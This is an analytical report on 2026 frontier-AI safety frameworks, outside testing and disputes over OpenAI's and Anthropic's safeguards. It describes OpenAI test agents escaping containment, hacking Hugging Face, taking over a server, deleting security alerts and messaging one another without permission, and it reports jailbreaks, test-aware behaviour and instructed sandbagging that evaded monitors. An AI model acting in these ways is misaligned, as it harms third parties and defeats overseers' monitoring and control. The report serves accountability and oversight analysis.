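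For Astra, the four unnamed companies did the main outside testing for jailbreaks. Their clean result is encouraging but not conclusive, because OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks. One part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-chip time. OpenAI said its internal testers could read Astra's chain of thought and the private rules behind the safeguards, which made weaknesses easier to find. The outside testers could see which safeguard had blocked a request, but the card doesn't suggest that they had the same access as insiders. They may also have missed the new jailbreaks because OpenAI had already fixed them, or because the jailbreaks fell below the severity bar. Without dates, a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

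UK AISI's tests measured how Astra behaves after its safety training, so they covered that safeguard. They did not show whether the monitors around the released product would catch a bad action in time.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

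Companies seldom publish testing times, and the figures they do publish measure different things:

| Model | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | Some testers | Less than a week |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Reviewers of OpenAI's testing methods | Several weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | UK AISI | Six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak; total access not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research | Three days |
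| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | UK AISI | "Limited", with no figure |

These cases are too few to establish a trend after 2025, but they show that some testers of the most dangerous model OpenAI had released by then worked over a period of days.

OpenAI's point about automation has some merit, because a computer can run many tests in three days. Apollo ran one task at least 30,000 times. In 20,000 of those runs, the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, and Astra never falsified any. When something doesn't happen in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), or 0.015% here. A longer test would hardly have improved that figure.

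The figure applies only to that task under those conditions. At one of its higher reasoning settings, Astra wrote in 41.1% of samples that it might be in a test, and at the highest setting it did so in 50.6%. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and running the same scenario more often doesn't correct for this. People have to design more convincing scenarios, read the strange cases and follow them up. Apollo cited the short window and Astra's suspicions as reasons not to conclude much from the low rates.

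UK AISI also ran out of time to finish testing how easily people could monitor Astra during long tasks with tools, where an agent would have more chances to do damage than in a single answer. When OpenAI published the card, the institute was still testing whether Astra attacked forbidden targets only when it believed they were fake, so the results came too late to affect the launch.

### What evaluators may publish

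Outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI, which must approve anything they publish and reviews it for confidentiality and accuracy. The company offers to pay all of them, in money or model credits, and some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators who hope to test the next model still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

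OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, which it calls illustrative. The main terms are these:

- Evaluators may use their findings for non-commercial research, but need written approval before they publish.
- Confidential information includes unreleased models, everything those models produce, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract.
- In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and doesn't cover research results from the version available to the public.

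Under these terms, an evaluator who finds a serious danger a week before launch can tell OpenAI but usually can't tell the public. The restriction may continue after launch, because the definition of an unreleased model includes individual snapshots. If OpenAI releases a later snapshot than the one the evaluator tested, the evaluator could still need permission to publish the original results. The evaluator could repeat the test on the public model, but people would already be using it by then.

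In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. There is no sign that OpenAI altered that conclusion, but readers can't compare the approved report with the draft.

The Astra card is evidence that OpenAI does not use its approval power to remove all bad news. It includes UK AISI's finding that Astra wrote malicious code and invented false identities in simulated attacks, and Apollo's warning not to read much into results that made Astra look good. Approval could still affect which findings appear and how prominently, and outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI left out.

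### The security case for restrictions

OpenAI has good reasons for some of its control. A thief could do great harm with a helpful-only model, and Irregular's tests of Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases that attackers could have used before anyone fixed them. A badly contained test can also harm people directly, as two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed.

On 25 July, UK AISI began a hacking test in which it gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that block hacking. It told the models which simulated networks to attack, but not what they could do on the internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's model had left exposed and opened accounts with outside services. It also put a server containing attack code on the public internet, although the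 server didn't work as intended. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI (2026) reported that the institute counted 19 incidents, two involving OpenAI's model and the rest involving another lab's.

In the other incident, Irregular had meant to keep its test off the internet, but a configuration mistake left it connected. The invented target happened to have the same name as a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the real site and used login details it found there.

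On 4 August OpenAI promised to review its approach to third-party testing in the coming weeks. The review would cover how OpenAI decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects of evaluators on isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. It would also set clearer rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI announced no new restrictions that day and said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent testing.

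Stricter containment makes tests safer but less realistic. When UK AISI tested Astra's behaviour, other language models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. But Astra sometimes detected mistakes in the simulation, which left the institute unsure whether Astra would attack a real target. Better simulations would help, but evaluators with only a few days don't have time to build them.

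The dangers justify strict control over model weights, working attacks and test networks, but they are a much weaker reason to let a company's communications team approve an evaluator's conclusions. A contract could let the developer remove specified dangerous details and correct errors by a fixed deadline. The evaluator could then publish its overall judgment, the dates of its access and a note that it had left something out. This information would be of little use to an attacker, and the public could use the dates to check whether the test came before the launch.

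### When an evaluator objects

OpenAI sometimes changes its plans on outside advice. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tested what an attacker could achieve by retraining a copy to be as dangerous as possible. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods instead. It changed the retraining in response, then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can judge the disagreements for themselves. The Astra card has no such list, and it doesn't reveal whether any evaluator advised against the launch or whether OpenAI asked evaluators for their opinion on it.

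None of the contract terms that OpenAI has published let an evaluator delay a release. After the launch of GPT-5.5, Transformer argued that outside testing has limited value if evaluators can't verify the final safeguards and the company doesn't have to listen to them. OpenAI itself decided when to hold Astra back and when to release it. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it considered Astra's safeguards sufficient, while its internal red-teamers were still running a new round of attacks. It released the model two days later.

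A rule could require developers to let a qualified evaluator test the final safeguards, and to answer any serious objection publicly before launch instead of publishing it afterwards. The developer would still decide whether to launch. Giving every evaluator a veto would be hard to defend, because an organisation with three days of access may be wrong, and a company could respond by inviting only agreeable testers.

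For now, governments are the outsiders with real power over a launch. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the company complied but said it didn't want this to become the long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). That same month, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to shut down two models already in use, Quartz (2026) reported.

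## Disputes over what the rule required

Showing that a safeguard came late requires knowing which safeguard was due and when. Companies and their critics can disagree about this even when they agree on when everything happened. They may interpret the rule differently, or the company may have changed the rule's wording shortly before it would have applied.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, and it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI had set a warning level on each of three tests, which covered finding and exploiting software flaws, doing so consistently, and carrying out complete attacks on a simulated network. Earlier models had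 fallen short on at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI said its safeguards against misuse were ready at launch. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, screened conversations with a two-stage monitor and tracked suspicious accounts. It also withheld full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale (Fortune, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute still developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, and red-teamers working for OpenAI found six more. OpenAI launched anyway, partly because it expected its account monitoring to catch people who got past the other safeguards. Critics could fairly ask whether these protections were good enough, but the main dispute was about a different set.

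When a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A skilled hacking model with aims of its own might break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it runs in, or disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on. Within days of the launch, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had broken California's new law by failing to follow its own framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

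OpenAI argued that the requirement didn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. It wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model at High in cybersecurity needs these safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

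### Which reading fits the framework

The framework sets out its levels in a table with columns for capability, risk and safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how a model that could get around sandboxes and monitors might undermine the company's control of every other danger. The safeguards column limits the requirement to large-scale use but doesn't mention autonomy, which OpenAI could have added as a second condition.

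OpenAI can reply that safeguards are meant to address the risk described beside them. If that risk arises only when a model has both hacking skill and autonomy, a model with only hacking skill doesn't pose it. The framework also links misalignment to autonomy in a separate list of abilities that OpenAI is still studying. There, OpenAI requires a safeguards report on misalignment for a model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any category.

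But that passage is also a problem for OpenAI, because it already covers autonomous models that are High in cybersecurity. A cybersecurity rule that applied only to autonomous models would therefore add very little. The argument isn't conclusive, because OpenAI calls the items in that list "potential" responses and may have wanted a firmer rule for cybersecurity.

A third passage supports the Midas Project's reading more clearly. OpenAI lists the arguments it might use to show that its protection against a misaligned model is adequate, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". To use that argument, the company would present evidence in a safeguards report that the model lacks autonomy, and the Safety Advisory Group would judge it. Under OpenAI's 2026 reading, the company doesn't have to make that case if the model lacks autonomy.

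Taken together, the text favours the Midas Project, though OpenAI's reading is arguable. The choice affects which date a reviewer would look for and what OpenAI would have to prove:

| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | High in cybersecurity, with large-scale internal use | The same, plus long-range autonomy |
| When safeguards were due | By the first day both conditions held | By the first day all three conditions held |
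| What OpenAI would have to show | Adequate safeguards by that day | That the model lacked autonomy |
| Weakest point in its case | It judged its own monitoring inadequate for this purpose | It had no robust test of autonomy |

On either reading, the relevant date is when OpenAI began using the model itself, not the public launch, because the rule concerns OpenAI's own use. That use began before 5 February, but the system card doesn't give the date. If the safeguards were required and missing at launch, OpenAI's staff had already been using the model without them.

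By then, OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for about five months, and the system covered all internal use of Codex through its standard tools. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed a model's actions afterwards and couldn't stop them. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would therefore have needed some other argument, such as strong evidence that the model had no harmful aims. OpenAI said that its monitoring suggested a low tendency towards misalignment, which is some evidence for that argument but falls well short of a full report.

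### Did the model lack autonomy?

OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work done through a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

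The system card has evidence on both sides. In one simulated attack, GPT-5.3-Codex kept control of a machine despite unreliable connections, which OpenAI took as a sign of stronger long-range control. In another, it set off security alerts, found a key left in a log, and used the key to delete the alerts. The model had been told to attack, so this isn't evidence about its aims, but this kind of skill would make a misaligned model hard to monitor. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of work.

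However, the outside tester Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a set of realistic, multi-stage attacks. It sometimes gave up or asked for hints, and the testers had to tell it to continue. OpenAI's simulated networks also lacked the active defences of a well-protected target. A model that succeeds in them might not manage a real attack alone, as OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy requires.

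Apollo Research found that, when told to sabotage AI research, the model achieved near-perfect scores and did better than human practitioners. The tasks were short and didn't test whether it could hide what it had done. Apollo still warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model is unable to do, and OpenAI's defence was an argument of that kind.

OpenAI also applied two standards of proof in the same document. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had it. With such weak tests, OpenAI could hardly have ruled out autonomy to the standard it used for cybersecurity. The framework didn't require it to, because OpenAI had not yet set a threshold for long-range autonomy. The practical problem with OpenAI's reading is that it makes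 a firm duty depend on something the company can't measure, so nobody, including OpenAI, can tell when the duty begins.

Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, since that party could have been clearer. In criminal cases, they tend to read unclear wording in favor of the accused. A framework judged as a public promise resembles the contract, but fining a company for breaking it calls for more of the caution courts show in criminal cases. OpenAI could therefore have failed to do what it led people to expect and still not deserve a penalty.

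The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release, and that argument is hard to rebut. The framework was almost ten months old by then, and the clause was not obscure. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, singled it out in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* and wrote that only the cybersecurity category triggered it.

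### What followed the complaint

In February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, was then building a programme to hold AI companies accountable, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August over a later event, the breach of Hugging Face, and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

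California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office accused the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring they needed (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). In the suit, his office also blames a lack of safeguards for the Hugging Face hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026) and calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). A court could decide these claims without ruling on what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

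It is also unclear how far the disputed sentence is legally binding. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California. But the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published on 28 May to meet the state's law, has no equivalent rule requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. A company that moves its legal commitments to a new document can leave out a clause without deleting it from the old one. In July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

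The July breach weakened OpenAI's defence for its later models, because the models involved reportedly worked alone for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's own condition about autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were.

The breach also started an argument about whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. One test requires that a model can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Johnston thought that a plain reading covered the models, but conceded that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. A single breach is also poor evidence that the models could exploit flaws in many systems. Critics would have a stronger case under the second test, but they would still have to show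 that the attack was new in kind and the target was hardened. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

In its February note, OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. Six months later, it was still preparing the next version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In the meantime, the note worked much like an amendment. On the day the change first mattered, it narrowed the duty OpenAI accepted, without a new version of the framework or an entry in its change log.

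### Claude Opus 4 and the security standard

Anthropic changed its rule openly, but the timing was almost as awkward. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not determined that it did. The safeguards included filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, two-person approval for access to the model's weights, and limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because the weights are a very large file, these limits would slow a thief who was copying them.

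Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard eight days earlier, so that the standard no longer required it to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, objected that a company shouldn't quietly weaken a standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

The timing was probably not a coincidence. Anthropic put three versions of its policy into effect in the year before the launch. If it had chosen the dates at random, the chance that at least one would fall in the last eight days was about 6%. The dates suggest that the launch prompted the change, but they don't establish the motive, which may have been innocent. A company studies a standard most closely when it is about to apply it, and may then discover that part of the standard is badly drafted or aimed at the wrong attacker.

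A better test is whether Anthropic's security on 22 May would have met the old standard. If so, the change didn't affect the launch. If not, Opus 4 could launch as planned only because Anthropic had either changed the rule or approved interim measures in place of the missing protection. Anthropic's published reasons for the change don't show which was the case.

Critics also said of the same launch that Anthropic had let an earlier promise lapse without keeping it. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. The promise was meant to keep the company from writing the ASL-4 rules when its models were already close to that level and it knew exactly how much each rule would burden it. By the time Anthropic activated ASL-3, its policy no longer contained the promise, and the company had not set out the ASL-4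 safeguards in detail.

Anthropic had done part of the work in March 2025, when it added a higher threshold for weapons, based on whether a model could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. It also said that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4 protection. A company can check a model against a threshold before it has designed the corresponding safeguards. So whether Anthropic kept the substance of its promise depends on whether "defining" a level means only setting its threshold or also specifying its safeguards. OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra, since it was still rewriting its framework when it could no longer rule out the Critical level.

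### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The change of 24 February 2026 was much larger. The new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause training unilaterally. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put some of the strictest protections in the industry-wide part.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone. Anthropic also found that test results often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it doubted that a single company could achieve the strongest security without government help. It replaced the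 old commitment with regular Risk Reports and a public plan for improving its safeguards.

The revision left Anthropic's legal commitments unchanged. Before California's law took effect in January, Anthropic had announced that a separate compliance framework would cover its legal duties and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy". This was clearer than OpenAI's position in February, because readers knew in advance which document was meant to satisfy the law. It also meant that Anthropic considered itself free to withdraw the promise to pause, which was probably the most demanding part of the policy.

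### Is a late change a breach?

One argument is that rewriting a promise to pause in order to avoid pausing amounts to breaking it. A company doesn't need a promise to make it do what it already wants to do, so a promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive. If the company can rewrite the promise then, the promise never constrains it, and the people who relied on it are in the same position as if the company had broken it. Employees may have joined because of the promise, and legislators may have held back from writing a stricter law. On this view, it makes no moral difference that the company followed the wording in force when it acted.

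The person who receives an ordinary promise can also release the other person from it. A safety framework is in effect a promise to the public, but the public has no obvious way to agree to a change, so a company that releases itself from the promise takes the public's role as well as its own.

Those who defend changing the rules openly point out that the early rules were guesses. Anthropic wrote its first policy before anyone had much experience of testing for these dangers, and it replaced its testing schedule after about a year. Holding a company to a mistaken rule wastes effort that could go into better protection. Open changes also give critics something specific to criticise. Greenblatt could object to Anthropic's new security standard because he could compare it with the old one.

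Another argument is that if critics treat every relaxation of a rule as a betrayal, companies will learn to write rules so vague that they permit almost anything and never need relaxing. OpenAI kept the same framework for well over a year while Anthropic repeatedly revised its own, but that doesn't mean OpenAI was more tightly bound, because it could explain what it had meant by inconvenient wording instead of revising the framework.

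These arguments justify some late changes better than others. They are stronger when a company has learned something about the danger, such as that an attacker is less of a threat than it thought or that a safeguard doesn't work, because the new rule then serves the original purpose better than the old one did. They are weaker when the company has found that keeping the promise is harder than it would like, because the promise was supposed to hold even when keeping it became hard.

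Anthropic justified narrowing its security standard by its assessment of the danger, so the change is defensible if that assessment was sound. Its reasons for dropping the commitment to pause were mixed. It had learned from experience how unclear test results could be, but it already had strong competitors when it made the commitment in 2023 and could have foreseen that some of them would not stop. The argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe may still be correct, but that would be a reason to think Anthropic should not have made the promise in that form. People who trusted the promise have a fair complaint even if withdrawing it was the right decision.

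### What a fair amendment would need

A company needs a procedure for correcting its rules that it can't also use to avoid following them. Each part of such a procedure addresses a problem in these cases.

A company should tell the public before it relaxes a rule. OpenAI's governance framework allows up to 30 days after a significant update to publish the change and the reasons for it. A company with that rule could relax a requirement on day 0, release a model on day 10 and publish the change on day 30, too late for objections to affect the release. Requiring 30 days' notice before the change takes effect would prevent this. A company should be free to tighten a rule immediately, since delay would only prolong the danger.

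A company that changes a rule should explain whether it did so because it learned something about the danger or because it found the rule too burdensome, and give its evidence. It should also disclose whether any current or planned model would fail the old rule. The main question about Anthropic's 2025 change was whether its security already met the earlier standard, and Anthropic could have answered that in one sentence.

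The company should keep a dated change log that lists every promise it adds, weakens or removes, so that a commitment can't disappear unnoticed between versions. The log should also explain what existing words mean. If OpenAI had needed to log its reading of the autonomy clause as a change, it would have had a reason to settle the clause's meaning before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready.

A model should stay under the version of a rule that applied when the company began testing it for dangerous capabilities, even if the rule changes during the review. The company would have to record the date testing began, preferably with an independent timestamp, so that it could not later claim the review had not yet started. This removes most of the temptation to change a rule for a particular launch, because the change would not apply to that model.

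The last requirement has drawbacks. If each review takes three months and a new one starts every month, about three models will still be under the old rule when a new rule takes effect, and staff will have to apply two sets of requirements at once. Occasionally the old rule will also be plainly wrong, and following it for another three months would do no good.

For those cases, a company could ask for an exception for a single model. Someone outside the team that wants to launch the model, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, would have to approve the request, and the company would announce the exception before the release. OpenAI's framework already requires part of this, since the company must publicly acknowledge any decision to lower its safeguards because a rival has done so. Under this procedure, if Anthropic's security fell short of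 the old standard in May 2025, the company could have released Claude Opus 4 as an announced exception, said which kinds of insiders it could not yet protect against, and changed the standard afterwards for later models.

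## Safeguards during training and internal use

Critics can check whether safeguards were in place by the date of a public launch, but training and internal use usually begin unannounced, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. Even the company can find it hard to decide which date to check against, because a model gains ability gradually over weeks of training while staff use successive copies of it for tests, coding and research.

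Developers switch off safeguards during testing to measure what a model can do. A rule that requires safeguards only after a test shows that a model is dangerous can't protect anyone during that test.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models left the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July. A week later it added that the more capable model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, only a small number of staff used the prototype, which was comparable in scale to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

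OpenAI already had automated monitors that might have caught the agents, but they did not cover all of its research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they did not run on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

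OpenAI had also missed or misjudged several warnings:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff let the test continue |
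| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal server | Repaired the server and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, about six weeks after the observations in late May and two weeks after the June alert. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to find evidence that its own models were responsible. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

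OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". OpenAI therefore admitted a mistake in the blog post but only a missed opportunity in the report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the report's wording.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to defend. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a server by exploiting a flaw previously unknown to the software's maker, since it had reported the flaw the day before. The takeover was evidence about the models' hacking ability as well as about the server, so a reviewer would want to know whether anyone told the Safety Advisory Group.

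Axios reported that in the weeks after OpenAI lost control of a test, Anthropic and Meta each said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### Had the prototype reached Critical?

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nathan Calvin of Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed that rating. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, thought that if the breach didn't count as Critical, the company needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI answered that it was conducting a thorough review, and later said it would take the results to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

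The critics have a stronger case under the framework's test for new kinds of attack on hardened targets, and OpenAI's own technical report supports part of it. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", and called the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

OpenAI could reply that a single breach doesn't establish a general ability. It could also reply that the breach showed what hundreds of agents could do by pooling their work and using a great deal of computing power, while the framework is about what a model can do. The second reply is weaker because OpenAI tested Astra with up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI seems never to have given the prototype the higher rating, since on 1 September it described Astra as the first model it was designating Critical.

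By 25 July, a Critical rating would have changed little for the prototype, because OpenAI had already stopped all training and use of it and its derived models. The rating would have mattered more on 6 July. If OpenAI had decided then that it could not rule out Critical, it would have had a strong reason under its own framework to stop before the tests resumed, although the company might have argued that running a test is not "development".

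### The Astra timeline

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best publicly documented use of the Critical rule, because the company gave dates for several of the steps.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| From 20 July | OpenAI restricts research work after the breach and, for two weeks, pauses some training, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | It announces that it can't rule out Critical capability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security requirements |
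| 18 August | It discloses the two-week pause and says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and announces that the safeguards are sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It releases Astra and publishes the system card |

The two-week pause was not an application of the Critical rule. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the pause together with its new security measures, and told reporters that those measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that the pause had followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden its training systems. OpenAI hasn't published the pause's start and end dates, but if it began as soon as the company understood what had happened,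 on about 20 July, it ended several days before the determination on Astra.

The rule had a clearer effect from 7 August, when OpenAI slowed work on Astra "as required by the company's preparedness framework" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). It also kept larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold until it had set higher standards for the systems used for those runs.

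OpenAI's descriptions of the largest run leave it unclear whether the new safeguards came before all of its training. On 18 August OpenAI called the run "planned", as if it had not yet begun, but on 1 September it said it had "restarted" the run. If OpenAI had stopped the run partway through, some of the training came before the safeguards.

The new safeguards required a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much as the monitored models use for inference, which is producing their reasoning, answers and actions. If a group of agents uses 1,000 chip-hours, the monitors use about 200 more. Monitoring adds a smaller percentage to a whole training run, because the run also uses computing power to update the model's weights.

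Turning on a monitor that adds a fifth to the computing bill should cause a visible jump in the company's usage records. That jump could help a reviewer establish when monitoring started, and it would be harder to fake afterwards than a dated memo.

### What came before 7 August and what came after

| Safeguard | When it applied | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of most internal coding agents and many frontier training runs | Before | It was running before the July breach |
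| Stronger isolation for research work that runs code | Began before, continued after | OpenAI started on 20 July, and was still moving work to the new systems on 18 August |
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | Probably before | OpenAI describes the extra rule for Astra as an addition to this one |
| Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools | From the determination | OpenAI added the requirement once it made the determination |
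| Strictest security for all Astra work | After | A "significant number" of tasks still fell short on 18 August and remained paused |
| Encryption of Astra's saved weights | Probably after | OpenAI was putting it in place on 7 August |
| Tests of Astra's behaviour before wider internal use | Unknown | The system card gives no date |

The first safeguards were mostly general ones, which OpenAI had introduced or strengthened because of the breach. Those designed for a model that might be Critical came with the determination or afterwards. In the meantime, OpenAI limited the danger by pausing work that didn't yet comply, so a missing safeguard on 18 August doesn't mean staff were using Astra without it.

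The period before 7 August is harder to assess. OpenAI paused work on Astra that day, so some training, testing or other use was already under way without the stricter protections. The OpenAI system card says that the framework required safeguards for Astra's internal use because of its hacking skill and its ability to act autonomously. OpenAI had treated these two conditions as a combined requirement in February, when it argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was exempt. A reviewer would need to know when Astra first met both conditions and how widely staff were using it by then, but OpenAI has not published either.

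The system card also describes a new procedure for internal use. A version of Astra must first pass tests of whether it respects its instructions and limits. OpenAI then gives access to a restricted group before making it more widely available as a coding agent. This gives internal use something like a launch date, which a reviewer could compare with the date of the tests.

### When did Astra cross the threshold?

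Nobody outside OpenAI can tell when Astra crossed the Critical threshold, and OpenAI may not be able to either. That would require the dates of the last test that put Astra below Critical and the first that put it at or above that level. OpenAI hasn't said when it last found Astra to be below the threshold. On 7 August it wrote only that tests "over the past few days" had shown a large advance.

If OpenAI paused most of Astra's training for two weeks from about 20 July, the model it tested in early August had learned little since mid-July, so it probably had much of its hacking ability by mid-July. But OpenAI says only that it paused "certain" training, and the argument is weaker if that was a small part of Astra's training.

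An incident on 19 July provides even weaker evidence. According to OpenAI, a different model from the same family as Astra regained administrator access to one of the company's internal services. But that model relied on material other agents had left behind, and its later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour, differed from Astra's.

OpenAI took until 1 September to confirm the rating partly because it needed a new test. Astra had scored 100% on an existing one, and OpenAI suspected that it might have seen the answers. The new test used 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently, between June and August 2026, so OpenAI could not have run the complete test much earlier. Its experts also needed time to see whether Astra could attack hardened systems, and the rating depended partly on their results.

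If OpenAI kept older copies of the model, it could narrow the range by testing them. But an older copy might fail because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools, so the answer would be a best estimate.

Future models may also hide that they have crossed a capability threshold by doing badly on tests on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing when researchers told it to, but there is no evidence that it did so unprompted in its capability tests. If a later model did, the company could, in good faith, record the crossing weeks late.

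### A rule that worked, or a rule that came late?

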